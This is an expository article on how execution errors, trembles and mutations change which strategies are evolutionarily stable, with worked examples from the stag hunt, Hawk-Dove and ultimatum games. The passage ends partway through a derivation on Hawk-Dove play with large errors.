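# Imperfect execution in evolutionary games and in trained agents: when mistakes change which strategies are stable

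## Games, stable strategies and the ways play can go wrong

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations in which members interact and the behaviours that do best become more common. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain animal conflict, and economists and learning theorists now apply it to almost anything that spreads by inheritance, imitation or trial and error. Most of its models assume that players always perform the action they choose, but real players sometimes don't. An animal that means to stand its ground may run, a trader may press the wrong key, and a software agent in training often takes random actions by design. Researchers who study imperfect execution ask whether the strategies that would win if players made no mistakes still win when they do.

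In the stag hunt, each of two hunters can pursue a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) sets out the traditional version, in which a stag is worth 1 to each hunter if both pursue it and 0 to a hunter who tries alone, while a hare is worth some amount a between 0 and 1 whatever the other hunter does. In a large population where a share x hunts stag, stag hunters earn x on average and hare hunters earn a. Stag hunting therefore spreads to everyone if x starts above a and dies out if x starts below it. The point x = a separates two basins of attraction, which are the sets of starting points that lead to each stable state.

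Suppose a hare is worth 0.8 and 85 per cent of the hunters initially intend to hunt stag. If no one makes mistakes, the whole population ends up hunting stag. But if every hunter does the opposite of what he intends one time in ten, only 78 per cent hunt stag at first (76.5 per cent on purpose and 1.5 per cent by mistake). Hunting stag then yields 0.78 on average, less than the 0.8 from hunting hare, so the population shifts towards hunting hare.

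If all players make errors at the same rate e, below one half, the dividing line sits at x = (a − e)/(1 − 2e). With a = 0.8 and e = 0.1, it rises from 0.8 to 0.875. Once e exceeds 1 − a, in this case 0.2, stag hunting cannot last even if everybody intends it. In this game, shared errors enlarge whichever basin was already larger, so they can also help cooperation. If the hare is worth only 0.3, the same 10% error rate lowers the line from 0.3 to 0.25, which makes stag hunting easier to reach.

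### Payoffs, equilibria and invaders

The entry rᵢⱼ of the payoff matrix R is the payoff to a player who uses action i against an opponent who uses action j. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities x = (x₁, …, xₙ) that add up to 1. The list can describe one player who randomises or a population in which a share xᵢ always uses action i, and the two readings are interchangeable in the theory. The expected payoff of action i against x is (Rx)ᵢ, the average of row i weighted by x, and the expected payoff of another mixed strategy z against x is zᵀRx.

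*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) uses a population form of Nash equilibrium. A mix x is an equilibrium if zᵀRx ≤ xᵀRx for every z, meaning that no alternative does better against x than x does against itself. The equilibrium is strict if every alternative does worse.

This leaves room for ties, and a newcomer that exactly matches the residents might still creep in. The evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, deals with that case. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 because they wanted to explain why animals so seldom fight to the death, and to do so, as Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, recount, without supposing that animals hold back for the good of the species. A strategy p is an ESS if two conditions hold for every alternative z:

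- zᵀRp ≤ pᵀRp, so that the newcomer does no better than the residents against the residents;
- if those two payoffs are equal, then zᵀRz < pᵀRz, so that the newcomer does worse than the residents against other newcomers.

A neutrally stable strategy satisfies the same conditions, except that the second uses ≤ instead of <. It prevents rare newcomers from spreading but does not necessarily eliminate them.

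In the stag hunt with a = 0.8, all-stag and all-hare are both strict equilibria and therefore ESSs. The mix of 80 per cent stag and 20 per cent hare is also a Nash equilibrium, since both actions then earn 0.8, but it fails the second condition for an ESS because the mix earns 0.96 against a newcomer who always hunts stag, while another such newcomer earns 1. The ESS definition covers only rare newcomers. All-stag withstands hare hunters while they make up less than a fifth of the population, a limit that Hofbauer and Sigmund call the invasion barrier, but a larger group displaces it. Errors that shift a basin of attraction also shift this barrier, so a strategy can remain an ESS while becoming much easier to dislodge.

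### The replicator equation

An ESS is a static notion. To find out where a population goes, one needs a law of motion, and the usual choice is the replicator equation:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Rx)ᵢ − xᵀRx]

Here ẋᵢ is the rate at which the share of strategy i changes, (Rx)ᵢ is the strategy's payoff in the current population, and xᵀRx is the population's average payoff. If a strategy's payoff is above average, its share grows at a rate proportional to both its advantage and its current share.

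In Maynard Smith and Price's best-known example, two birds meet over a resource worth b. Hawks fight for it and Doves back down. Two Hawks get (b − c)/2 each on average, where c is the payoff lost through injury. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of b and the Dove gets nothing, while two Doves share it equally. Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues set b = 2 and c = 4 in *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (2018), which gives payoff rows of (−1, 2) for Hawk and (0, 1) for Dove.

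When 20 per cent of the population are Hawks, a Hawk earns 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.4, a Dove earns 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the average is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.92. The Hawk share therefore grows at the rate 0.2 × (1.4 − 0.92) = 0.096, reaching roughly 0.21 after a tenth of a unit of time. The same arithmetic for any Hawk share h gives ḣ = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h). The share rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above, so any population that starts with both types settles at half Hawks and half Doves.

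The equation assumes that the game is the only source of differences in reproduction, so its predictions can fail even when players make no errors. Tarnita and Traulsen show that if one type also breeds faster for other reasons, what looks like a prisoner's dilemma (where defection always gives the higher payoff and should take over) can end in coexistence.

### What stability guarantees

A state is Lyapunov stable if a population that starts close to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it. *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund, 1979) proves that every ESS is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation. The proof uses the product P = x₁^p₁ · x₂^p₂ · … · xₙ^pₙ, which reaches its maximum only when x = p. Under the replicator equation, P changes at the rate P(pᵀRx − xᵀRx). The two ESS conditions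 together are equivalent to pᵀRx − xᵀRx being positive at every nearby x other than p, so P increases as the population returns to p.

Neutral stability guarantees less. Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, report that it implies Lyapunov stability when players meet in pairs, and that outside pairwise games even an ESS can fail to be Lyapunov stable. Kleshnina and colleagues add a third bird to the Hawk-Dove game that shows what Lyapunov stability alone permits. This bird, the Retaliator, fights Hawks and shares with Doves. Without Hawks, Doves and Retaliators behave identically and earn 1 each. A flock of Retaliators is neutrally stable, because a few stray Doves neither spread nor disappear and a stray Hawk does worse than the Retaliators. But if small disturbances keep adding Doves until they exceed two thirds of the flock, a Hawk earns more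 than 1 and can invade.

A population can converge to a mix of strategies that is not an ESS. In Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund's example, three types form a ring, and each earns something only when it meets the type before it. With payoffs of 1, 1 and 9 around the ring, every population that contains all three types converges to shares of 9/19, 1/19 and 9/19. This mix fails the test for an ESS because the square root of the largest payoff, 3, exceeds the sum of the other two square roots, 2. It is not even neutrally stable. A newcomer who plays the first type 20 percentage points less often and each of the others 10 points more often ties with the resident mix against the residents and beats it by 0.05 against other newcomers. So proving that mistakes stop a strategy from being an ESS does not by itself show that a population will abandon it; whether it does depends on the dynamics.

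### Kinds of noise

People use the word "noise" for several things that alter different parts of the replicator equation and can have quite different effects.

An execution error, or slip, occurs when a player selects one action and carries out another. Kleshnina and colleagues collect the probabilities in an incompetence matrix Q, whose entry qᵢⱼ is the probability that a player who intends action i executes action j. Because both players may slip, a player who intends i against one who intends k earns, on average, the sum of qᵢⱼqₖₕrⱼₕ over all pairs of executed actions j and h. QRQᵀ therefore replaces R in the equation, which is otherwise unchanged. Theorists call a slip a tremble when they let its probability shrink to zero, but the definition also allows frequent slips, which can eliminate either strategy in the Hawk-Dove game.

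Mutation changes the strategy itself. A Dove that fights once by mistake is still a Dove and has Dove offspring, whereas a mutant born to Doves is a Hawk for life. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the equation for uniform mutation, with a small constant inflow μ of every strategy: ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Rx)ᵢ − xᵀRx − nμ] + μ. The payoffs are unchanged, and the inflow μ is added outside the bracket. The difference is clearest in a population without Hawks, where mutation brings them back at the rate μ but execution errors leave their share at zero forever, however often Doves fight by accident.

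Misperceiving the other player's action has no effect in a single simultaneous encounter, because neither player acts on what they saw, but it matters once strategies respond to past moves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019), each player sees only a good or bad signal of what the opponent did, and the signal can be wrong for one player or for both at once. A player's payoff in a round depends only on their own action and signal, so they cannot use it to check what the opponent actually did. A wrong signal changes the player's next move, which changes the opponent's reply and later moves in turn. Observation errors therefore change the entries of R, which in a repeated game are the long-run payoffs of one strategy against another.

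Misperception and execution errors can have effects in the same direction but still need to be modelled separately. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) models players who cooperate according to each other's reputations. Misperceiving an action alters the rule by which observers assign reputations, while an execution error at rate μₑ multiplies the probability of cooperating by 1 − μₑ, so defectors never make execution errors. Under Stern Judging, a norm that approves of helping the good and refusing to help the bad, both types of error raise the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires.

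When players copy others who seem to be doing well, noise in observed payoffs affects whom they copy. *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which cooperators see 1 − α times the defectors' true payoff Π_D, and defectors see 1 − β times the cooperators' true payoff Π_C. When payoffs have only a weak influence on copying, the growth of cooperation depends on (2 − β)Π_C − (2 − α)Π_D. If α = β, the errors change only the speed of evolution. If they differ, the errors can also change its direction. Suppose cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, and α and β are at the limits of the range the model allows, so that cooperators perceive none of the defectors' payoff and defectors see the cooperators' payoff doubled. Cooperation then spreads once more than three quarters of the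 population cooperate, although defectors always earn more. With α and β fixed, these errors are closer to bias than to noise in the everyday sense.

Imperfect execution also differs from fluctuation in the payoffs themselves. In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) model a shared random shock to everyone's payoffs in each generation. Even when the shocks average zero, they add a term to the equation that pushes the population towards an even mix of strategies, so cooperators can survive alongside defectors in a prisoner's dilemma. The shocks have no effect if they change every entry of the payoff matrix by the same amount.

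Randomness in a decision rule is the easiest to confuse with execution errors, since in both cases players sometimes choose options that don't have the highest payoff. Under the logit rule, which Hofbauer and Sigmund discuss, players who revise their strategy choose option i with a probability proportional to e raised to the power (Rx)ᵢ/τ, where τ sets the amount of randomness. The replicator equation's growth term disappears, and ẋᵢ becomes this probability minus xᵢ. In the Hawk-Dove population with 20 per cent Hawks, Hawk's payoff is 0.6 higher than Dove's. A revising player picks the worse option about 35 per cent of the time when τ = 1 and about 0.25 per cent of the time when τ = 0.1. Under this rule, players choose an option less often the further its payoff falls below the best one, whereas with a fixed Q the error rate stays the same however much payoff the error loses.

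### Intended and executed play

With execution errors there are two mixes to keep track of. The intended mix x gives the share of the population that selects each action, and the executed mix y gives the frequency with which each action occurs. They are related by y = Qᵀx. (Kleshnina and colleagues print Qx, but since the rows of Q sum to 1, it takes the transpose to produce frequencies that add up properly.)

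Payoffs depend on the mix of actions performed, y, but players inherit intentions, so selection acts on the mix of intentions, x. A player who intends action i earns the average of the payoffs (Ry)ⱼ, weighted by the chances qᵢⱼ of performing each action j, and the share of players with that intention grows or shrinks accordingly. In the stag hunt, going after the stag is still the better choice if more than 80 per cent of hunters actually do so, but mistakes change the share who must intend to for that to happen.

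An observer normally sees only y. Suppose a field biologist records fighting in 40 per cent of cases and retreat or sharing in the rest.

| What the birds' slips are like | Share that intends Hawk |
|---|---|
| No slips | 40% |
| Every bird slips 20% of the time | 33% |
| Every bird slips 40% of the time | 0% |
| Hawks slip 50% of the time, Doves never | 80% |

All four fit the record perfectly. The biologist has one observed number and three unknowns (the intended share and a slip rate for each type), and more fieldwork would only make that one number more precise. Kleshnina and colleagues note that "we cannot ask species about their strategy choice". Following individual birds helps only to a limited extent, because a bird that fights in 60 per cent of its encounters could be a Hawk with a 40 per cent slip rate or a bird that mixes on purpose.

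If the observer knows Q, they can usually recover the intended mix by inverting the relation, x = (Qᵀ)⁻¹y. This fails when Q has no inverse. For example, if every bird slips exactly half the time, fights make up 50 per cent of the record whatever the birds intend.

The ambiguity matters as soon as the errors stop, because executed play then changes to x. The four populations in the table look alike while they make errors, but without errors one would fight in 80 per cent of cases and another would never fight.

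## Proofs about vanishingly small mistakes

Mistakes that happen one time in a million leave play almost exactly as intended, but they can still decide which of two strategies does better if the two earn exactly the same when nobody errs. Such ties are common in games with several stages, because a strategy for one of these games includes plans for situations that may never come up, and a bad plan doesn't lower the player's payoff until its situation arises.

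### An untested threat

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, reduce the game to two offers. A High offer gives each player 2, and the responder always accepts it. A Low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if she accepts, and both get 0 if she rejects.

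This game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, the proposer offers Low and the responder accepts. In the other, the proposer offers High because the responder plans to reject a Low offer. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone in this second kind, since a Low offer would earn the proposer 0 instead of 2, and the responder's plan doesn't lower her payoff because she never has to act on it. The equilibrium also holds if she would only sometimes reject. If she would accept a Low offer with probability y, offering Low earns the proposer 3y on average, so High is at least as good as long as y is no more than 2/3.

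Backward induction rules out the threat. It finds the best choice at the last decision in the game, then works back to the first. A responder who faces a Low offer does better by accepting it, and a proposer who foresees this offers Low. These plans are a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means they form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, whether or not play reaches that point.

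The economist Reinhard Selten introduced that idea in 1965 but found that it left some difficulties about unreached parts of a game unsolved. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he proposed a stronger test based on mistakes. In a perturbed game, every action c has a minimum probability η(c) greater than zero, and players can use only strategies that respect these minimums. If the minimums at one decision add up to T, a player who intends the mix x executes y = η + (1 − T)x. The slips therefore follow the same pattern whatever the player intends. (A learning program that explores by trying every action now and then is playing a perturbed game in this sense.)

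An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in some sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities all shrink to zero. Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew has at least one such equilibrium, and that all such equilibria are subgame perfect.

Suppose the minimum probability of each action in the small ultimatum game is 1 per cent. A proposer who intends to offer High then offers Low once in a hundred times. Against such proposers, accepting Low offers earns the responder 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.99 on average, and rejecting them earns 1.98. The responder therefore accepts as often as the rules allow, 99 per cent of the time. A Low offer then earns the proposer 2.97 on average, so the proposer switches to it. With a minimum of one in a million, rejecting Low offers lowers the responder's average payoff by only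 a millionth, but she still does better by accepting, and the rest of the argument is the same. If only responders trembled, proposers who intended to offer High would never offer Low, and the threat to reject Low offers would survive.

Rejecting a Low offer is a weakly dominated strategy because it never does better than accepting and sometimes does worse. When two players choose simultaneously, the perfect equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. Players sometimes prefer a Nash equilibrium that isn't perfect. Dán's *Computational Game Theory* (2025) gives a game in which both players get 2 if they both choose action A and 1 if they both choose action B, while a third action earns nothing. A player who switches from A to B still gets 2 if the opponent chooses A, and gets 1 instead of 0 if the opponent chooses B. Any tremble towards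 B by the opponent therefore makes B the better choice, and both players end up with 1.

Small enough trembles cannot remove a strict equilibrium, because a player who leaves it loses a fixed amount, so hunting stag and hunting hare both survive in the ordinary stag hunt. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, gets a different result by letting hunters prepare first, inspect each other's equipment and call off the hunt if they dislike what they see. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, two hare hunters get 2 each, and when only one hunts stag he gets 1 and the other gets 3. Everyone prepares for hare, but one time in a hundred an opponent equips himself for stag by mistake and goes through with it. A patient hunter can prepare for stag every time, call off each hunt in which the opponent has brought hare nets, and wait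 for the mistake. If inspection is almost perfect, this beats hunting hare as long as each delay reduces the payoff by less than about 1 per cent. When mistakes are rarer, the loss from each delay has to be smaller.

Trembling-hand reasoning also depends on how players interpret unexpected moves. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) explain that backward induction treats other players as rational in the future even if they have just done something that seems irrational, which makes sense if that move was a mistake. Under forward induction, players instead look for a rational motive behind the unexpected move.

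### Why sequential games rarely have an ESS

Untested plans are an even bigger problem for evolutionary stability, because an ESS must do better than any alternative that ties with it against the residents. We can apply this definition to the ultimatum game by letting chance decide who proposes, so that each strategy specifies both an offer and a response. If we then lower the proposer's payoff for a successful Low offer from 3 to 1, High is the best offer whatever responders do. In a population that offers High and would accept Low, a newcomer who offers High and would reject Low earns exactly the same as the residents, both against them and against other newcomers. The strict inequality in the ESS definition therefore fails, and the game has no ESS. Heller (2014), in *Stability and Trembles in Extensive-form Games*, gives equivalences of this kind as the reason sequential games rarely have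 an ESS.

In *Evolutionary stability in extensive two-person games* (1983), Selten again used trembles to solve this problem. A strategy b is a limit ESS if some sequence of perturbed games, with minimum probabilities shrinking to zero, has an ESS bₖ in each game such that bₖ approaches b. Some of the minimums may be zero in this version, so every ordinary ESS is also a limit ESS. In the altered ultimatum game, occasional slips towards Low give acceptors a small advantage over rejecters. Offering High and accepting Low is then an ESS of every perturbed game and therefore a limit ESS of the original, while offering High and rejecting Low is not a limit ESS.

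Trembles therefore rule out some equilibria but allow more strategies to count as stable. Selten wanted the broader definition of stability because some models of animal conflict had plausible solutions but no ESS, and he tried it out on contests in which animals go through many rounds of ritual fighting and escalation. In *Evolutionary Game Theory*, van Damme (1991) reports a result of Samuelson's that connects the two uses of trembles. In contests where opponents always have different roles, such as owner and intruder, the limit ESSs are the perfect equilibria in pure strategies that have no payoff-equivalent alternative.

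Another way to deal with equivalent strategies is to count them as one. Ganzfried (2025), in *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games*, does this for strategies that differ only in situations that the player's own earlier choices rule out. His algorithm found seven symmetric equilibria in a signalling game about cancer, three of which were ESSs. Combining strategies this way doesn't help in the altered ultimatum game, because the proposer's choice, not the responder's, rules out the Low offer.

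### Heller's counterexample

Heller showed that a limit ESS need not be neutrally stable, using a game with a single stage and three actions. Eric van Damme had published a proof of the contrary in 1987, and later papers called his result well known.

| Payoff to | against c₁ | against c₂ | against c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| c₂ | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| c₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without mistakes, c₁ is not neutrally stable. Newcomers who play c₂ earn as much against c₁ as the residents do, and they earn 3 against each other, where a resident would earn 1. Under the replicator equation, any positive share of c₂ eventually takes over the population. In a population with 98 per cent c₁ and 1 per cent each of c₂ and c₃, c₁ earns slightly more than c₂ at first, but c₃ dies out so fast that c₂ earns more after about a fifth of a unit of time.

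Now give each action a minimum probability of 1/k, with k at least 4. Players who favour c₁ as much as they can execute it with probability 1 − 2/k and each of the other actions with probability 1/k. In a population of such players,

- c₁ earns 2(1 − 2/k) + 1/k + 4/k = 2 + 1/k;
- c₂ earns 2(1 − 2/k) + 3/k + 1/k = 2.

Since c₃ earns nothing, c₁ is strictly the best action. Playing it as often as possible is therefore an ESS of every perturbed game in the sequence, so c₁ is a limit ESS.

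Accidental plays of c₃ protect c₁, which earns 3 more than c₂ against an opponent who plays c₃ but 2 less against one who plays c₂. As long as c₂ and c₃ occur only by mistake, they are equally common and c₁ earns more than c₂. If a share s of the population starts to intend c₂, c₂ becomes more frequent while c₃ stays at 1/k. The advantage of c₁ then shrinks to 1/k − 2s(1 − 3/k), which reaches zero at s = 1/(2k − 6). This threshold is 1/194, or about 0.5 per cent, at k = 100 and about 0.05 per cent at k = 1,000. As k grows and the perturbed game approaches the original, c₁ can therefore withstand only smaller invasions.

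The definition of a limit ESS permits this because of the order of its limits. For each k, the strategy has to withstand mutants whose share is below a threshold that may depend on k, and k goes to infinity only afterwards. The mutants can therefore always be rarer than the mistakes. If the mutants' share is instead fixed at 1 per cent while the trembles shrink, c₂ wins in every perturbed game with k above 53.

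Van Damme's proof failed at the same step. In each perturbed game, c₂ players do strictly worse than c₁ players against the residents, so the second ESS condition, on how newcomers do against each other, doesn't apply. In the limit, the two do equally well against the residents, so the second condition applies and is not met.

Heller fixes this by requiring one barrier for the whole sequence. A strategy is a uniform limit ESS if there is a single share ε̄ such that the residents outperform any group of mutants smaller than ε̄ in every perturbed game. The strategy c₁ does not qualify because its barrier shrinks to zero. A short proof shows that every uniform limit ESS is neutrally stable. If the mutants' share is held at any value below ε̄ while the trembles vanish, the residents' strict advantage can shrink to a tie but cannot become a loss, and neutral stability requires only that the residents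 do no worse than the mutants.

Requiring a limit ESS to be neutrally stable as well would not be enough. Heller adds an earlier stage in which each player privately chooses between playing the game and taking a fixed payoff, and both get 2.5 if both choose the fixed payoff. The strategy of choosing the fixed payoff and planning c₁ in case of play is a limit ESS. It is also neutrally stable, because players who use it never reach the second stage and anyone who insists on playing gets at most 2. But when trembles occasionally take players to the second stage, a small group that plans c₂ does better there, provided the trembles are rare enough compared with the size of the group.

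The counterexample affects the general theorem more than its applications. Heller reports that the limit ESSs in the applied papers he cites, including work on repeated games, all satisfy the uniform definition. The example also depends on how common each tremble is. If slips towards c₂ were more than one and a half times as common as slips towards c₃, c₁ would not be an ESS of the perturbed games, but a limit ESS needs only one favourable sequence of trembles. Heller had earlier proposed requiring a strategy to be the limit of ESSs under every pattern of trembles that reaches all actions. Neither this requirement nor the uniform definition implies the other.

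### Backward induction under rare mutation

None of these definitions describes how a population changes over time. Two models of that change reach opposite conclusions about the threat to reject Low offers. The noise in both models comes from mutations, which change the strategy itself, rather than from execution errors.

Hart (1999), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, proves that rare mutation leads to backward induction if populations are large. In his basic model, a separate population of m players occupies each decision point, and each player has one fixed action. In every period, one randomly chosen member of each population may change its action. With probability σ, selection moves that player to an action that currently earns more, if there is one. With probability μ, mutation assigns a random action. Otherwise the player keeps its action. As μ goes to zero and m to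 infinity, the system spends almost all its time in states where nearly everyone has the backward-induction action, even at decision points that play does not reach.

Suppose all proposers offer High and most responders would reject Low. In small populations, chance alone is enough to end this state. Acceptors and rejecters earn the same, so random mutations let their shares drift until more than two thirds of responders would accept Low. Low offers then earn more than High ones and spread. In large populations this drift would take extremely long, but another mechanism ends the state.

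Let m = 10,000, σ = 0.5 and μ = 0.0001. A mutant who offers Low appears about once every 20,000 periods. The mutant earns less than the other proposers, but selection can act only when that player's turn comes, so the mutant also lasts about 20,000 periods on average. At least one Low proposer is therefore present about 63 per cent of the time. While one is present, accepting earns slightly more than rejecting, and a rejecter whose turn comes switches with probability 0.5. This far outweighs mutation, which turns an acceptor into a rejecter only about once in 20,000 turns.

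Large populations also help at decision points several steps away from actual play. A mutant at an unreached point affects nobody's payoff, so selection doesn't act on it, and in a large population it will usually still be there when the next mutation occurs. The mutations needed to reach such a point can therefore accumulate one at a time instead of all occurring at once, which would be extraordinarily rare. The order of limits matters again, because outcomes other than backward induction can persist in some games if the mutation rate goes to zero while the population size stays fixed.

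Hart assumes that players see all earlier moves, that backward induction has a unique solution, that mutation rates in different populations are of the same order, and that μm stays above some positive number. Ziv Gorodeisky later removed the last condition in *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction* (2006). The assumption that every decision point has a separate population matters more. Xu (2013), in *Evolutionary stability in general extensive-form games of perfect information*, proves that if one player can move more than once along the same path, other outcomes may remain stable however large the populations become. In a companion paper, *The instability of backward induction in evolutionary dynamics* (2013), Xu finds that the backward-induction outcome itself may fail to be stable in large populations.

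### Noisy responders

Gale and colleagues study the small ultimatum game with the replicator equation and a steady inflow of random strategies. If x is the share of proposers who offer High and y the share of responders who would accept Low, then

ẋ = (1 − δ₁)x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) + δ₁(½ − x)

ẏ = (1 − δ₂)y(1 − y)(1 − x) + δ₂(½ − y)

In each line, the first term represents ordinary selection. The second represents players who, when they revise their strategy, mistake the game for a different one and pick at random. These players make up a fraction δ₁ of proposers and δ₂ of responders.

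When almost everyone offers High, 1 − x is close to zero, and so is the selection pressure against rejecters. Noise among responders meanwhile pulls them towards an even split, at which a Low offer is worth only 1.5. Noise among proposers has the opposite effect, because it supplies the Low offers that make rejection costly. When both kinds of noise are small, they balance near x = 1 if

δ₂/δ₁ = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)].

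For y between 1/2 and 2/3, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, no balance is possible, and only the backward-induction outcome is stable. Above that ratio there is a second stable state. In that second state, at a ratio of 10, nearly all proposers offer High and about 47 per cent of responders would reject a Low offer. These results hold however small the two noise levels become, as long as their ratio stays the same.

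The backward-induction outcome is even harder to reach in the full game. Gale and colleagues simulated a version with 40 units to divide and a minimum offer of 1, starting from populations in which all strategies were equally common. The usual offer settled at 9 when responders were ten times as noisy as proposers, 7 when the two were equally noisy, 2 or 3 when responders were a tenth as noisy, and 1, the backward-induction offer, when they were a hundredth as noisy. The exact numbers depend on which strategies confused players choose, and Gale and colleagues attach little weight to them. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* connects the two versions by identifying a small game within the full game for each of the full game's imperfect equilibria.

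Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier than proposers because people pay less attention when less is at stake. If nearly all offers are High, a responder's policy on Low ones hardly affects her earnings, whereas a proposer who misjudges the responders can lose a lot. When noise in the simulations decreased as the stakes rose, the usual offer was 9 for all sixteen parameter combinations tried from the same starting point. The outcome still depended on that starting point, and offers ended up at 1 if all responders were initially willing to accept anything.

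The threat does not persist in every such game. If a successful Low offer paid the proposer 5 instead of 3, Low would earn an average of 2.5 against evenly split responders, more than the 2 from High. The backward-induction outcome would then prevail at any noise ratio, unless confused responders were especially likely to reject.

The disagreement with Hart comes mainly from how strongly a rare Low offer affects responders. Under Hart's selection rule, only the sign of a payoff difference matters, so one Low proposer among 10,000 has the same effect as a thousand. In the replicator equation, selection is proportional to the size of the difference, so it almost disappears when Low offers become very rare. Hart notes that large populations may weaken selection if it depends on the size of payoff differences, and Gale and colleagues exclude rules under which all responders switch at once over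 an arbitrarily small gain. The replicator's assumption seems more realistic for people who learn by trial and error, since they can hardly notice a loss they suffer once in thousands of rounds. Even so, Gale and colleagues expect random shocks to produce backward induction in the "ultralong run", which they consider too long to matter for laboratory experiments.

With execution errors, the ratio of the two noise levels matters much less. Suppose proposers slip 0.1 per cent of the time and responders 10 per cent, and there are no mutations. At least 0.1 per cent of offers are then always Low, so under the replicator equation the share of responders who intend to accept keeps rising. Nothing pulls that share back towards one half, because a responder who rejects by accident still intends to accept next time. Eventually responders accept 90 per cent of Low offers, which makes a Low offer worth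 2.7. Proposers therefore abandon High, even though responders slip a hundred times as often as proposers do. The process is slow. If nearly all proposers start with High and only 1 per cent of responders intend to accept Low, it takes almost 7,000 units of time for Low to become the better offer.

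## Exact analysis of large mistakes in one-shot games

Trembles that shrink to zero matter mainly when strategies tie. But many players make mistakes often enough to change their payoffs directly. A tennis player, for example, might put one ambitious shot in five into the net. Game theorists model such players by letting each mistake have any probability and working out the consequences exactly. They call these models games under incompetence.

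Beck and Filar (2007), in *Games, Incompetence, and Training*, studied mistakes in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Beck, Ejov and Filar (2012), in *Incompetence and impact of training in bimatrix games*, extended the idea to players with separate payoffs. They asked what a player gains by making fewer mistakes, through practice, as in tennis, or by buying military equipment. They found that equilibrium payoffs can depend on skill in complicated ways, and that the number of equilibria may change at transition points. In 2018, Kleshnina and colleagues applied the idea to evolving populations, such as animals that make errors in a new habitat and gradually learn to avoid them.

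### From intentions to payoffs

The population's competence level λ controls how error-prone its players are, through the incompetence matrix Q(λ) = (1 − λ)S + λI. A player who intends action i carries it out with probability λ. With probability 1 − λ, the player instead draws an action from row i of S, which gives the probabilities with which a complete novice who intends i plays each action. That row may also give i itself some probability, so 1 − λ is usually larger than the actual error rate.

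Against the executed mix y, a player who intends action i earns (QRy)ᵢ on average. Since y = Qᵀx, this equals (QRQᵀx)ᵢ. The payoff matrix for intentions is therefore R(λ) = Q(λ)RQ(λ)ᵀ, and the replicator equation becomes

ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(R(λ)x)ᵢ − xᵀR(λ)x].

Multiplying out the matrix separates the effects of each player's errors:

R(λ) = λ²R + λ(1 − λ)(SR + RSᵀ) + (1 − λ)²SRSᵀ.

The first term covers encounters in which both players act as they intend. In the middle term, SR is the payoff when only the player acts as a novice, and RSᵀ is the payoff when only the opponent does. The last term covers encounters between two novices. Because the formula includes λ², payoffs can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as skill steadily improves.

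### Small errors and the persistence of an ESS

A critical value of λ is one at which an equilibrium appears, disappears or changes its stability. Suppose the error-free game has an ESS, and let λᵘ be the largest critical value for that equilibrium. Kleshnina and colleagues prove that if errors are small enough for λ to exceed λᵘ, the game with errors also has an ESS, which approaches the original one as λ approaches 1.

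The proof concerns small deviations from the ESS. If they all die out exponentially when there are no errors, they still do so when the payoffs change slightly, and the payoffs in R(λ) change smoothly with λ. But not every ESS has this property. If a newcomer earns as much as the residents against residents, and earns less than they do only against other newcomers, its share declines more slowly than exponentially. The proof doesn't cover such cases. If λ = 1 is itself a critical value, no λ exceeds λᵘ, so the theorem doesn't apply to any value of λ.

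How small the errors must be depends on the game. In the stag hunt from the first section, universal stag hunting survives error rates of up to 20 per cent if a hare is worth 0.8, but only up to 1 per cent if it is worth 0.99.

Kleshnina, Filar and Gonzalez Tokman (2018), in *Nonlinear learning and learning advantages in evolutionary games*, let competence λ change over time. They call the period before λ passes λᵘ permanently the "evolutionarily weak phase", because invaders may keep the population from reaching the original ESS during this period. If errors instead vary seasonally but stay small, the population can follow a small cycle close to the ESS.

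### Hawks and Doves with large errors

Kleshnina and colleagues' main example is the Hawk-Dove game from the first section. The rows of S are (0.3, 0.7) for Hawk and (0.6, 0.4) for Dove. At λ = 0, birds that intend Hawk therefore fight only 30 per cent of the time, while birds that intend Dove fight 60 per cent.

If a share h of the birds intends Hawk, the share that actually fights is

y = 0.6(1 − λ) + νh, where ν = 1.3λ − 0.3.

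The number ν is the extra probability of fighting that comes from intending Hawk instead of Dove. Fighting earns 1 − 2y more than not fighting, so

ḣ = h(1 − h)ν(1 − 2y).

Unless ν is zero, both intentions can coexist only if y = 1/2, which requires

h = (6λ − 1)/(13λ − 3).

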